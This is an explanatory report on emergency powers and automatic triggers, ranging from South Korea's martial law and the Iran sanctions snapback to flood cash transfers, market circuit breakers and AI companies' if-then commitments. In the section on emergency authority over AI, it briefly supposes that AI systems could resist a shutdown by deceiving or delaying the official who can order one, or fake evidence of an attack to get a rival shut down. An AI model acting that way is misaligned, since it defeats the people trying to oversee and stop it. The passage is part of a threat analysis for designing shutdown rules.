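Emergency powers are legal authority to act faster or more broadly than normal rules allow during a declared emergency. They save time mainly by letting one person or a small group decide without first winning a vote. An American president can order a nuclear launch without declaring an emergency, but in most other crises, leaders must declare one before they can skip the usual steps. Debate then comes after the act, when a legislature or court decides whether it can stand, so the time this review takes matters as much as the time saved.

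### How emergency powers work

About 90% of national constitutions provide for emergencies. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* defines these provisions as the rules on who can declare an emergency, when they can do so, and who then has which powers. Two more rules set who can end the emergency and when it lapses if nobody acts.

South Korea's president can declare martial law to meet a military threat or keep public order, according to Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law*. The cabinet must review the declaration first. A military commander then takes control of the courts and the administration and can restrict the press. The president must lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly's members demand it.

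American presidents can declare a national emergency alone, which lets them use at least 136 powers that Congress has written into law. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have kept one about Iran going since 1979. Congress can end an emergency against the president's wishes only if two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

Emergency powers mostly shorten the decision stage. Some also speed up implementation, for instance by letting officials take over trucks or buildings without negotiating. But they don't speed up acceptance, because whoever declares the emergency must first believe the threat is real. In Britain in 2020, even the broadest emergency law could have saved only the week between acceptance and lockdown.

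### Dictators, rising majorities and deference

In a crisis the Roman Senate would ask the consuls, the republic's two chief magistrates, to name a dictator with nearly complete power for up to six months, as Weiss recounts in *Binding the Bound*. The people who declared the emergency were usually not the ones who gained power from it, which gave them less reason to invent one. But the Senate could not enforce the time limit against men whose armies were loyal to them. Sulla took the dictatorship without a time limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

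In 2004, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a different limit, with terrorist attacks in mind. The executive could act alone for a week or so. After that, the emergency would end unless the legislature renewed it every two months, with a larger majority required each time.

| Period | Votes needed | Opponents who could end it, out of 100 members |
|---|---|---|
| First week or so | none | none |
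| Next two months | majority | 50 |
| Two months after that | 60% | 41 |
| Two months after that | 70% | 31 |
| Every later renewal | 80% | 21 |

A governing party with 55 of the 100 seats could therefore keep an emergency going by itself for a little over two months, and would then need votes from its opponents. In Tsebelis' terms, the scheme starts with a single veto player and adds more over time.

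A threat might last longer than six months, and 21 members could then end powers that the other 79 thought essential, or demand favours for their votes. Ackerman answers that a government with a lasting problem should pass an ordinary law. But a government can also avoid the rising majorities by using an ordinary law from the start. South Africa's constitution has a mild version of the scheme, in which an emergency lapses after 21 days unless parliament extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, and any further extension needs 60%. When COVID-19 arrived, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under a separate law. A minister could extend that a month at a time without a vote in parliament, and it lasted more than two years.

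Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule expect evasion of this kind. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), which Weiss summarises, they argue that only the executive has the information and the chain of command to handle a modern crisis. Legislators know less, struggle to act together and are loyal to their parties, while judges know even less and are unelected. In a crisis, the executive uses an old statute written for another purpose, and the legislature stands aside or grants further powers. Posner and Vermeule think laws meant to prevent this fail, and that public opinion restrains the executive instead, since leaders need people to trust their motives.

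Weiss objects that people may not obey rules they had no part in making. In 2020 many Americans protested against governors' lockdown orders or ignored them, and state legislatures then tried to take away the governors' powers. If an order needs millions of people to cooperate, the time saved by skipping the legislature may be lost in carrying it out. This matters less for an order that only a few officials have to carry out, such as grounding aircraft.

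### Do stronger powers save lives?

In data from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, natural disasters that affected similar numbers of people killed more of them where the constitution gave the government more emergency powers. If concentrated power helped governments respond, fewer people should have died in those countries. The data include ratings of how easily each government can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so, such as the power to suspend rights, seize property or dissolve parliament. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the difference in deaths. How easily the government could declare an emergency made no significant difference overall.

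The pattern was much the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, so it would be a mistake to conclude that using the powers caused the deaths. Constitutions that let leaders suspend rights may be more common in countries whose governments prepare badly for disasters. The analysis adjusts for income and type of government, but those are crude measures of competence. Still, the data show no sign of the benefit that is supposed to justify the powers.

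The pandemic gave a second test, since 99 governments declared emergencies in the spring of 2020 alone. Among 144 countries, those whose responses violated democratic standards that year did not report lower COVID-19 death rates than the others. Governments that censor journalists may also undercount deaths, so the true comparison could be worse for them. Fast, lawful orders could still be useful. An earlier lockdown in England might have saved lives, and it would not have required censorship.

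### Do emergencies weaken democracy?

*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if the usual risk were 2% a year, it would rise to 3.5%, and most emergencies would still pass without lasting damage. The 2019 version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever*, put the increase at 59%. Lührmann and Rooney described that version in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). Their data contained 54 cases of serious erosion, and 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy.

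The title about fever raises the main difficulty. An emergency, like a fever, can be a symptom of an illness as well as make it worse, because leaders who already want to weaken democracy have an extra reason to declare one. An invented example shows how much this could matter. It covers 1,000 years of government, added up across many countries. In 100 of those years, the leader wants to weaken democracy, and these leaders succeed in 8% of years and declare an emergency in 30%. In the other 900, democracy erodes in 1% of years and the leader declares an emergency in 10%. The example assumes that emergencies themselves have no effect on whether democracy erodes.

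| | Years | Expected cases of erosion | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an emergency | 120 | 3.3 | 2.75% |
| Without one | 880 | 13.7 | 1.56% |

In this hypothetical example, democratic erosion is 77% more likely in emergency years, which is close to the real result, even though the emergencies don't cause any of it. Lührmann and Rooney adjusted for factors such as economic development and inequality, but a leader's intentions are much harder to measure.

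The reason for an emergency can help show whether declaring it causes democratic decline or is a symptom of it, because leaders cannot cause events such as earthquakes. *Political Consequences of Natural Disasters* (Rydén, Povitkina and colleagues, 2024) compared emergencies using data on 170 countries from 1960 to 2019. Most measures of democracy fell when governments declared emergencies over armed conflict or mass protest, did not change when the reason was terrorism, and rose when it was a natural disaster. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* also found that established democracies declined after emergencies over human-caused domestic events, but not after natural disasters. Abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

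Those results suggest that the declaration alone does little harm, and that much of the 75% comes from the conflicts and leaders behind it. But IGCC's *Climate disasters are putting democracies to the test* reports that repeated natural disasters make democratic backsliding 1.5 times more likely, and attributes this mainly to emergency measures that governments find hard to reverse. Repeated disasters may do damage that a single one doesn't.

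Governments are also more likely to declare emergencies unlawfully after political turmoil than after natural disasters, according to *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* by Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali. They examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, or 13%, to be unlawful. Unlawful declarations were more common under autocratic governments. Among emergencies over domestic events, they were also more common in countries whose constitutions list many grounds for declaring an emergency, so a longer list does not seem to keep leaders within the law.

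Case histories better support the claim that emergencies can speed up a democratic decline that has already started. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* covers five countries, including Turkey and Hungary. In Turkey, President Erdoğan's party had been tightening its hold on the courts and the media for years before the failed coup of 2016. Under the emergency that followed, his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. Voters also approved a new presidential system during the emergency, while opponents could barely campaign. Hungary's government has ruled under a series of emergencies since 2015, first over migration, then COVID-19, then the war in Ukraine. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes the law of 30 March 2020 that let the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree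 with no end date.

The Institute chose countries where democracy had already declined, so its cases show how emergencies can have this effect but not how often they do. An emergency let these governments do in months what would otherwise have taken years of votes and court cases, and the same speed makes emergency powers attractive in a real crisis.

### Six hours in Seoul

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, accusing the opposition of sympathising with North Korea. The National Assembly overturned it before morning. The times below come from Newsday (2024).

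| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:29 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law |
| 11:00 p.m. | It takes effect, and crowds gather outside the Assembly |
| about midnight | More than 150 members have arrived, enough for a vote |
| 12:35 a.m. | The speaker opens the session |
| 1:02 a.m. | Members vote 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| about 4:30 a.m. | The cabinet meets and martial law ends |

The vote came two hours and 33 minutes after the declaration. Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* puts Yoon's speech six minutes earlier, at 10:23. It notes that the leader of Yoon's party joined the call to annul the order.

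The rules helped a great deal, because a single chamber could end martial law by simple majority and the president had no veto. Members also had almost nothing to debate, since they had already made up their minds. But the Assembly also needed luck and courage. Soldiers had orders to seize the building, and members who arrived after them struggled to get in. The 67-year-old speaker climbed a fence. If the soldiers had moved an hour sooner, the Assembly might never have had a quorum. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the crowds, the parliamentary staff and hesitation among the troops all helped to stop the takeover.

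The courts took much longer. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office by a vote of eight to nil on 4 April 2025, 122 days after he declared martial law (I-CONnect, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*). It also held that judges can review a declaration of martial law even though the decision is highly political, according to a translation of *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*. Changing the rules is slower still. On the second anniversary of the declaration, President Lee Jae Myung was promising safeguards against a repeat, including a constitutional revision (The Korea Times, *Lee vows sweeping social reforms, eradication of injustices on martial law anniv*, 2026; Ji, *Two years on, Lee vows to make another insurrection unthinkable*, 2026).

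### Russian assets and American tariffs

In December 2025, the European Union used Article 122, an emergency provision in its treaties, to get round a possible veto by Hungary. EU countries had frozen about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's money after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but all 27 governments had to renew the sanctions every six months, so Hungary alone could have released the money by refusing. On 3 December the European Commission proposed a ban on transferring the money back to Russia, on the grounds that this would endanger Europe's economy. The Council agreed on 12 December by qualified majority, which normally requires at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population.

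Nine days is fast for the EU, but the money was already frozen and the next renewal was weeks away. The emergency article mainly removed vetoes. Governments could defend that because one country could otherwise have undone a policy that nearly all the others supported. As usual under this article, the European Parliament had no vote. The remaining check was the EU's courts, which usually take more than a year to decide a case.

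Courts also checked the use of emergency powers in the United States. On 2 April 2025 President Trump declared that the country's trade deficits were a national emergency and announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that no president had used for tariffs before 2025. The first of these tariffs took effect on 5 April. A trade court ruled against them on 28 May, but an appeals court let the government keep collecting them during the appeal. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the law does not authorise tariffs.

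Congress could have acted sooner. The Senate voted more than once in 2025 to end emergencies used to justify the tariffs. The law entitles House members to a vote after a certain number of days, but the House's Republican leaders passed a rule that stopped those days from counting.

| Emergency act | From announcement or proposal to effect | How long the check took |
|---|---|---|
| Martial law in South Korea | 31 minutes | 2.5 hours to the vote, 6 hours until it ended |
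| EU ban on returning Russian assets | 9 days | usually more than a year for a court ruling |
| US global tariffs | 3 days | 56 days to the first ruling, 324 days to the final one |

The tariff case bears out half of Posner and Vermeule's prediction. A president used an old statute written for other purposes, and Congress failed to stop him. The courts did stop him, but they took 324 days, more than a hundred times as long as the tariffs took to start. By then the government had collected well over $100 billion. Importers could at least ask for refunds. Such a late check on power is much less useful when nobody can undo the act, which is a good reason to require quicker checks on the most drastic powers.

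Neither the EU nor the US case involved a sudden event. The American trade deficit was decades old, and the president gained the power to respond by declaring it an emergency himself. The Roman Senate's arrangement would have made that harder.

### How American states took powers back from governors

All 50 governors declared emergencies over COVID-19, under laws written mostly for hurricanes and floods. Weiss surveyed those laws and found that they gave legislators little choice beyond ending the whole emergency or accepting every order issued under it. A dispute about restaurant rules could therefore become one about whether there was an emergency at all.

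Schwab's *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* counts 16 states, with about 43% of the US population, where governors then lost some of their emergency authority. Legislatures reduced it in 15 of these states, and in the other, Michigan, the state supreme court struck down a 1945 law. The Center for Public Health Law Research has a higher count, with new limits in 21 states between January 2021 and May 2022, because it also includes laws that restrict health officials.

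Many of the new laws changed what happens if nobody acts. An emergency used to continue until somebody ended it, but in Kentucky it now lapses after 30 days unless the legislature extends it. Montana and Pennsylvania allow 21 days. Pennsylvania's legislators could not get the governor to approve their limit, so they put it to voters as a constitutional amendment, which passed in May 2021 by about 52% to 48%. Arkansas has a less strict rule for health emergencies, which last 60 days, and an extension takes effect unless a council of legislators vetoes it.

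Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks most of these changes went too far. Many state legislators have other jobs and are in session for only part of the year. He imagines a Montana wildfire that is 40% contained when the governor's 21 days run out and too few legislators can get to the capitol to vote. This scenario is plausible but hypothetical, and he leaves it to later research to test whether the limits have slowed any real response. He proposes that the legislature meet automatically when a governor declares an emergency. Weiss would still let the governor act quickly but add a fast-track vote on the content of the orders. Either proposal would allow earlier oversight without delaying the response.

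The evidence suggests that legislators who tried to limit governors' emergency powers during the pandemic were motivated more by party politics than by overreach, the reason they gave. Birkhead, Harden and Windett (2023), in *Executive-Legislative Policymaking Under Crisis*, compared the strictness of each governor's orders with the legislature's actions between 2020 and 2022. Strictness made no significant difference. Under a Democratic governor, however, a Republican legislature was about 80 percentage points more likely than a Democratic one to pass a bill on the pandemic, and about 40 points more likely to pass one limiting the governor's powers. The samples are small, and the study found no clear effect of party under Republican governors. Even so, a governor who uses emergency powers against a disputed threat should expect opponents to attack the powers as well as the policy.

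### Emergency authority over AI

Governments have begun to write emergency rules for data centres, though mainly to protect the electricity supply. A Texas law of June 2025 requires large new data centres to be able to cut their demand when the grid is close to failing. During a winter storm in January 2026, the US Department of Energy authorised the Texas grid operator to have data centres run on their backup generators. These powers would be little use against a dangerous AI system, because a data centre that switches to its generators keeps its computers running.

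Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, comes closer. It would regulate large data centres and let ministers give binding orders to regulated organisations when national security is at risk. Such an order could cover the computers running the AI systems if ministers could identify them.

Laws that give the executive broad power over companies can also work against safety. In February 2026, the US defense secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make Anthropic drop its limits on military uses of its models. A law that lets the government stop an AI system for safety reasons would need to be written more narrowly than the Act, or a later government could use it to force a company to run an AI system.

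A better design might draw on the South Korean rules. An official could order a shutdown at once, but the order would lapse within a day or two unless a legislature confirmed it, and a simple majority could end it sooner. A mistaken shutdown would interrupt computing for a few hours or days, which is serious for a hospital that depends on the system but much easier to repair than most errors in this field. An official with pre-delegated authority could act even faster, because nobody would have to declare an emergency first.

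Giving one person the power to decide might also make it easier for a unified AI coalition to block a shutdown, because it would have to deceive or delay only that person. The coalition could also try to get emergency powers used for its own benefit, for instance by faking evidence of an attack that seemed to require shutting down a rival's computers. Legislators who had to confirm the order might catch the fraud, but only if they had sources of information the coalition did not control.

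## Pre-agreed triggers that act without a new decision

A pre-agreed trigger is a rule that ties a specified action to a specified event, such as a cash payment to a flood forecast. When the event happens, the action follows unless someone stops it. Emergency powers, by contrast, save time only if someone decides during the crisis to use them. People still deliberate about triggers, but they do so beforehand, when they have more time.

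### The parts of a trigger

*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) divides a trigger of this kind into three parts: who can activate it, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes to have effect. The table gives a fuller list of six parts, illustrated with the "snapback", a 2015 clause for restoring UN sanctions on Iran.

| Part | What it settles | In the Iran snapback |
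|---|---|---|
| Indicator | what people watch | whether Iran keeps its nuclear commitments |
| Threshold | how much is enough | "significant non-performance" |
| Certifier | who declares that the threshold has been crossed | any one state in the nuclear deal |
| Action | what happens next | the old sanctions return after 30 days |
| Override | who can stop it | the Security Council, by a resolution that any permanent member can veto |
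| Expiry | when the rule lapses | 18 October 2025 |

A trigger can save more time than an emergency power because it can shorten acceptance as well as decision. In the hypothetical 35-day response, a trigger that fired at detection would skip the 20 days of acceptance and 5 days of decision, leaving only the 10 days of implementation. The threat would then grow 2.7-fold instead of 32-fold.

A pre-agreed trigger saves that time because nobody has to believe the warning before the action starts, but this means false alarms set off the action too. With the warning indicator described earlier, about 85% of the alarms would be false. Automatic action therefore makes most sense when the action does little harm or is easy to undo.

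### How the snapback turned the veto around

Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Some negotiators feared that Russia or China could veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal.

They solved this by changing the question the Council would vote on. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, explain that once a state in the deal complained, the Council would vote on whether to continue the relief from sanctions. If that resolution failed, the sanctions would return. A single veto could therefore restore the sanctions under the existing voting rules, where normally it would have blocked them.

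France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the clause in 2025.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 August | The three countries notify the Council, starting the 30 days |
| 8 September | South Korea, the Council's president that month, introduces the required draft to continue relief |
| 19 September | The draft gets 4 votes, with 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese draft to delay the sanctions by six months also gets 4 votes |
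| 27 September, 8 p.m. in New York | The 30 days end and, according to the three countries, the sanctions return |

The first two dates come from Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports the 19 September vote, and the last two dates come from Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN* (2025).

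No country needed to veto the draft on 19 September, because it was five votes short of the nine it required. Holding the vote on relief rather than on new sanctions still decided the outcome. The nine countries that voted against relief would have been just enough to pass new sanctions in an ordinary vote, but Russia or China could have vetoed them.

The 30 days also allowed time for deliberation. The three countries offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran reached an agreement with the inspectors in early September, but the agreement set no fixed dates, and the three countries did not think it was enough.

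The Europeans took far longer to use the clause than it took to work. They formally complained about Iran's breaches in January 2020, more than five and a half years before they notified the Council, and for much of that time they hoped to save the deal. By August 2025 they had little time left, because the clause would expire in October and Russia was about to take over the Council presidency. A trigger that a government must activate still has no effect until that government accepts that it should act.

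### The dispute over whether the sanctions returned

Russia, China and Iran deny that the snapback was valid. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, sets out their three main arguments:

- The Europeans did not finish the nuclear deal's own process for settling disputes, which should come before any notice to the Council.
- They did not negotiate in good faith.
- They had broken their own promises to help Iran trade, so they could not enforce the deal against Iran.

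Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification from a state in the deal that believes a significant breach has occurred. The text supports that reading, but the deal, which is annexed to the resolution, describes the earlier steps. The Europeans had themselves once rejected Iran's reasons for reducing its compliance because Iran had not completed the dispute process.

States had already argued over who could certify a breach in August 2020, when the United States tried to use the snapback. Most Council members said it no longer counted as a participant because it had left the deal in 2018. The drafters could have prevented the argument by listing the states by name and saying what happened if one withdrew.

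Enforcement was the larger weakness. A committee of all fifteen Council members oversees the sanctions and works by consensus, so any member can block it. The Secretary-General proposed experts to monitor violations, but the Council never approved them. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension of the experts' mandate, which had 11 votes in favour, according to the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia holds that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and left no legal basis for the meeting, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The dispute also affected the Council's other work. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reports that by August the Council had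 still not agreed on who would lead its committees that year.

The snapback removed the veto from the decision but left it in place for implementation. To remove it there too, the drafters would have needed to reverse the default, for instance by naming the experts in advance and letting them work until the Council voted to stop them.

Galbraith, writing just after the Council adopted the resolution, thought such clauses would make members more willing to agree to a measure, because they could get out of it later. But she recommended that most future triggers require more than one state to activate them. This would make a trigger harder to misuse or dispute, though probably also slower.

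### Paying people before a flood

Forecast-based aid comes closer to a fully automatic trigger. Aid agencies agree in advance who will receive money, which forecast will release it and where it will come from. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) studied a 2020 UN pilot on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh.

The pilot had two thresholds. On 4 July, forecasters put the chance of a roughly one-in-five-year river flow above 50%, which started preparations that included phoning 38,000 households to check their details. On 11 July, a shorter-range forecast showed the river rising at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level, which released the money. More than half of the 23,434 recipients had it by 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the main gauge. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, aid from the same UN fund arrived 100 days after the peak.

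With two thresholds, an agency can do cheap work on weak evidence and wait for better evidence before taking the expensive step. This also makes the stages of a response overlap, since staff were checking names a week before anyone knew whether the payments would go out.

Each household received about enough money for two weeks of food. In a later survey, recipients were 62% less likely than similar households without the money to recall going a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months after the payment, their life satisfaction was 18.7% higher. The comparison households did not get the money because they lacked a working account with the one mobile payment company the agency used. This made the selection of recipients close to random, but households with working accounts may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

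The previous study compared early money with no money. To measure the effect of speed itself, *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned villages in Bangladesh and Nepal to receive the same sum early or late.

| | Nepal, 2022 | Bangladesh, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 138 | 300 |
| Payment per household | $115 | $41 |
| Early payments began | 2 days after the peak | 2 days before the peak |
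| Later payments began | about 6 weeks after the peak | about a month after the peak |

A few weeks after the flood, households paid early scored 2.4% higher on a measure of food consumption than those not yet paid, and they reported less depression and more satisfaction with life. Once the other group had been paid, the two groups did about equally well, so the early gains did not lead to later losses. The gains were modest, as one would expect when both groups get the same money within weeks of each other.

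Neither study measured the harm from false alarms, because the flood came in each case. A false alarm does little harm here, since the money still goes to poor families. In the randomised trial, staff chose both groups of recipients before the flood, so the trial does not show whether waiting would have helped them choose better. According to the Financial Protection Forum's *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (2025), the 2024 programme kept the threshold of 0.85 metres above the danger level.

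### A pandemic fund that paid late

The World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the 2014 Ebola epidemic, to get money quickly to poor countries facing an outbreak. Part of it was insurance. Investors bought bonds and would lose some of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these among them:

- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
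- at least 250 deaths in the countries that count towards the trigger
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases, as calculated by an outside company

| Date in 2020 | What happened | Days since the WHO learned of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency | 30 |
| 31 March | Cases first meet the growth condition | 91 |
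| 16 April | The outside company reports that they have met it | 107 |
| 27 April | The facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries | 118 |
| 30 September | The last of the money has been transferred | 274 |

The growth test needed two weeks of data and then a report, so the earliest the conditions could have released money was 9 April. The Bank argues in its defence that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the facility paid. That is a fair point about need, though weak testing would also have kept the reported figure low. The insurance was also a reasonable deal for donors in the end, since it paid out more than the $107.2 million they had paid in premiums.

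The failure was clearer with Ebola. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) recounts that by July 2019 an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had killed about 1,700 people, but the insurance paid nothing because fewer than 20 people had died in a second country. Payment depended on spread across borders, even though the need for money depended on how bad the outbreak was. The condition also gave the fund no way to help stop an epidemic before it crossed a border.

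Waiting can make a response much more expensive. Tacheva and colleagues cite a WHO estimate that an effective response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic would have cost $5 million in the first month, but $490 million for one month about four months later. That is a 98-fold increase, equivalent to doubling roughly every 18 days.

The facility also had a separate cash fund that a committee could release at its discretion. The fund paid $61.4 million for Ebola in the Congo in 2018 and 2019, and transfers took only days once the committee approved them. In this case, a new decision by the committee was faster than the automatic rule. The insurance conditions were strict partly because investors charge more when a payout is more likely. The World Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020 and closed the facility the following year.

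Insurance of this kind can work well when the indicator can be measured quickly and closely tracks the damage. After Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica in late October 2025, an outside company checked the storm's central pressure and path against agreed limits. The World Bank (2025) announced a full payout of $150 million on 7 November, ten days after landfall.

### Stock markets and weak banks

American exchanges stop trading if share prices fall too far in a day. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the afternoon, and the next threshold is 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, according to SEC records.

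The halts did not stop the fall, and on 16 March the index closed 12% down. But they are meant to give people time to think and find buyers. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, while purchases of the worst-hit shares increased. The World Federation of Exchanges concluded that the halts were effective, though it represents the exchanges that run them.

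Finding good thresholds took several attempts. The first rules set them in points on the Dow Jones index, so each threshold became a smaller percentage fall as the index rose. The rule first halted trading on 27 October 1997, after a fall of only 4.5%. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and prices then dropped quickly to the second threshold, the President's Working Group told Congress. Regulators switched to percentage thresholds, which they set so much higher that the 2010 crash did not trigger them. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), by the exchange IEX, reports that regulators then lowered the thresholds and adopted the broader S&P 500.

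A known threshold can also change behaviour before it is reached. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt when share prices fell 5% and a full closure when they fell 7%. On 7 January the fall reached 7% within minutes of the first halt ending, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before the market closed. The government suspended the rule after four days of trading.

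American bank regulators use a slower trigger, called prompt corrective action. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that the banks would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. A 1991 law therefore ties regulators' actions to a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. As capital falls, the bank has to submit a plan to restore it and faces tighter limits on growth and dividends. If the bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or take control.

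The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the results in 2011, after hundreds of banks had failed. Every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed had cost the deposit insurance fund money. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as the losses from failed banks that had not gone through the process. Most regulators still thought the rules were useful because they encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

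The main problem is that capital is a late indicator. A bank often reports its losses well after it has made the bad loans. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised in March 2023 because the rules let it leave out losses on bonds it had not sold. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning, although the capital trigger had not fired.

### Rules that governments override

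A pre-agreed trigger works only if the people who can suspend it choose not to. EU members agreed in the 1990s to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income or face a procedure that could end in fines. In November 2003, France and Germany were both over the limit, but the other finance ministers suspended the procedure. Greece evaded the same limit by under-reporting its deficit for years.

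An override is still worth having, because nobody can foresee every case. The snapback's drafters made theirs difficult to use by requiring nine votes and no veto. Other rules could require officials to publish their reasons for stopping the action, or make the override lapse after a few days. The finance ministers of 2003 faced no such obstacle, and they were judging governments whose votes they might later need.

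### Mobilisation in 1914

Triggers do the most harm when they set off other parties' triggers. In 1914 the great powers of Europe had detailed plans to call up millions of men and move them by rail. A country that mobilised late risked facing a prepared enemy before its own army was ready, so each had a reason to mobilise as soon as a rival began.

| Date in 1914 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
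| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation |
| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop |
| 1 August | Germany mobilises and declares war on Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium, and Britain enters the war |

Germany's plan was the most dangerous, because it left no gap between mobilising and attacking. It assumed a war on two fronts and required the army to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days, so a dispute with Russia led directly to an invasion in the west. On 1 August the Kaiser, misled by a report that Britain might keep France out of the war, asked to send the whole army east. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him that nobody could improvise the movement of a million men.

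The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that these plans trapped the statesmen, who had meant mobilisation as a threat. Fritz Fischer, a German historian, had already argued that Germany's leaders wanted a war or at least willingly risked one, in which case the timetables were only the means of carrying out their choice. In a 1991 article, the American historian Marc Trachtenberg argued against the idea of a trap, saying that political leaders fully understood that general mobilisation meant war and that they kept control of the decision.

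The Russian orders support Trachtenberg's argument. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next day, so he could override the plan. But his generals told him that mobilising against Austria alone would disrupt any later mobilisation against Germany, so the plans had removed a milder option. The timetables probably didn't cause the war by themselves, but they shortened the time for diplomacy and left leaders to choose between doing very little and doing nearly everything.

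Automatic rules in different institutions can interact dangerously, as trading programs did in the 2010 crash. Designers can reduce this danger by testing rival triggers together and choosing a first action that a rival has no reason to fear.

### Authority given in advance

An institution can authorise a named official in advance to decide when to act, rather than rely on a formula. Company boards do this with their chief executives. The official can use human judgement and ignore an obvious false alarm. This saves the time needed for a collective decision, but the official still needs time to accept that the threat is real.

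NATO has given its military commander in Europe, an American general, some authority of this kind. In 2015, after Russia seized Crimea, the allies let him alert and prepare the alliance's rapid-reaction troops before agreeing to send them. Each ally could still veto deployment, but preparation could overlap with their debate, an arrangement similar to the flood pilot's two thresholds. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the allies activated their defence plans, which gave the commander more freedom to move forces. NATO began deploying parts of its response force the next day.

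Such permission is riskier when the act cannot be undone. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him. That made it harder for an enemy to prevent a response by killing the president, but it also meant that more people could start a nuclear war by mistake.

### If-then commitments for AI

AI companies have adopted triggers for their own models. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the best-known description of the approach is Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In his main example, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that users can't easily get that help from it. People who disagree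 about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on what to do if it does.

In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Several models have since reached a threshold, or come close enough for their developers to act.

| Date | Model | Company's finding | Action |
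|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic could not rule out serious help with chemical or biological weapons | tighter security and filters on dangerous requests |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind's early-warning level for cyberattacks, below the critical level | more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI treated it as "High" risk in biology, as a precaution | filters, monitoring and account bans |
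| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI treated it as "High" risk in cybersecurity | more monitoring and limits on who could use some abilities |

None of these findings kept the model off the market. Each company had safeguards ready or nearly ready, which is how a good trigger should work, but these cases therefore did not test the promise to stop.

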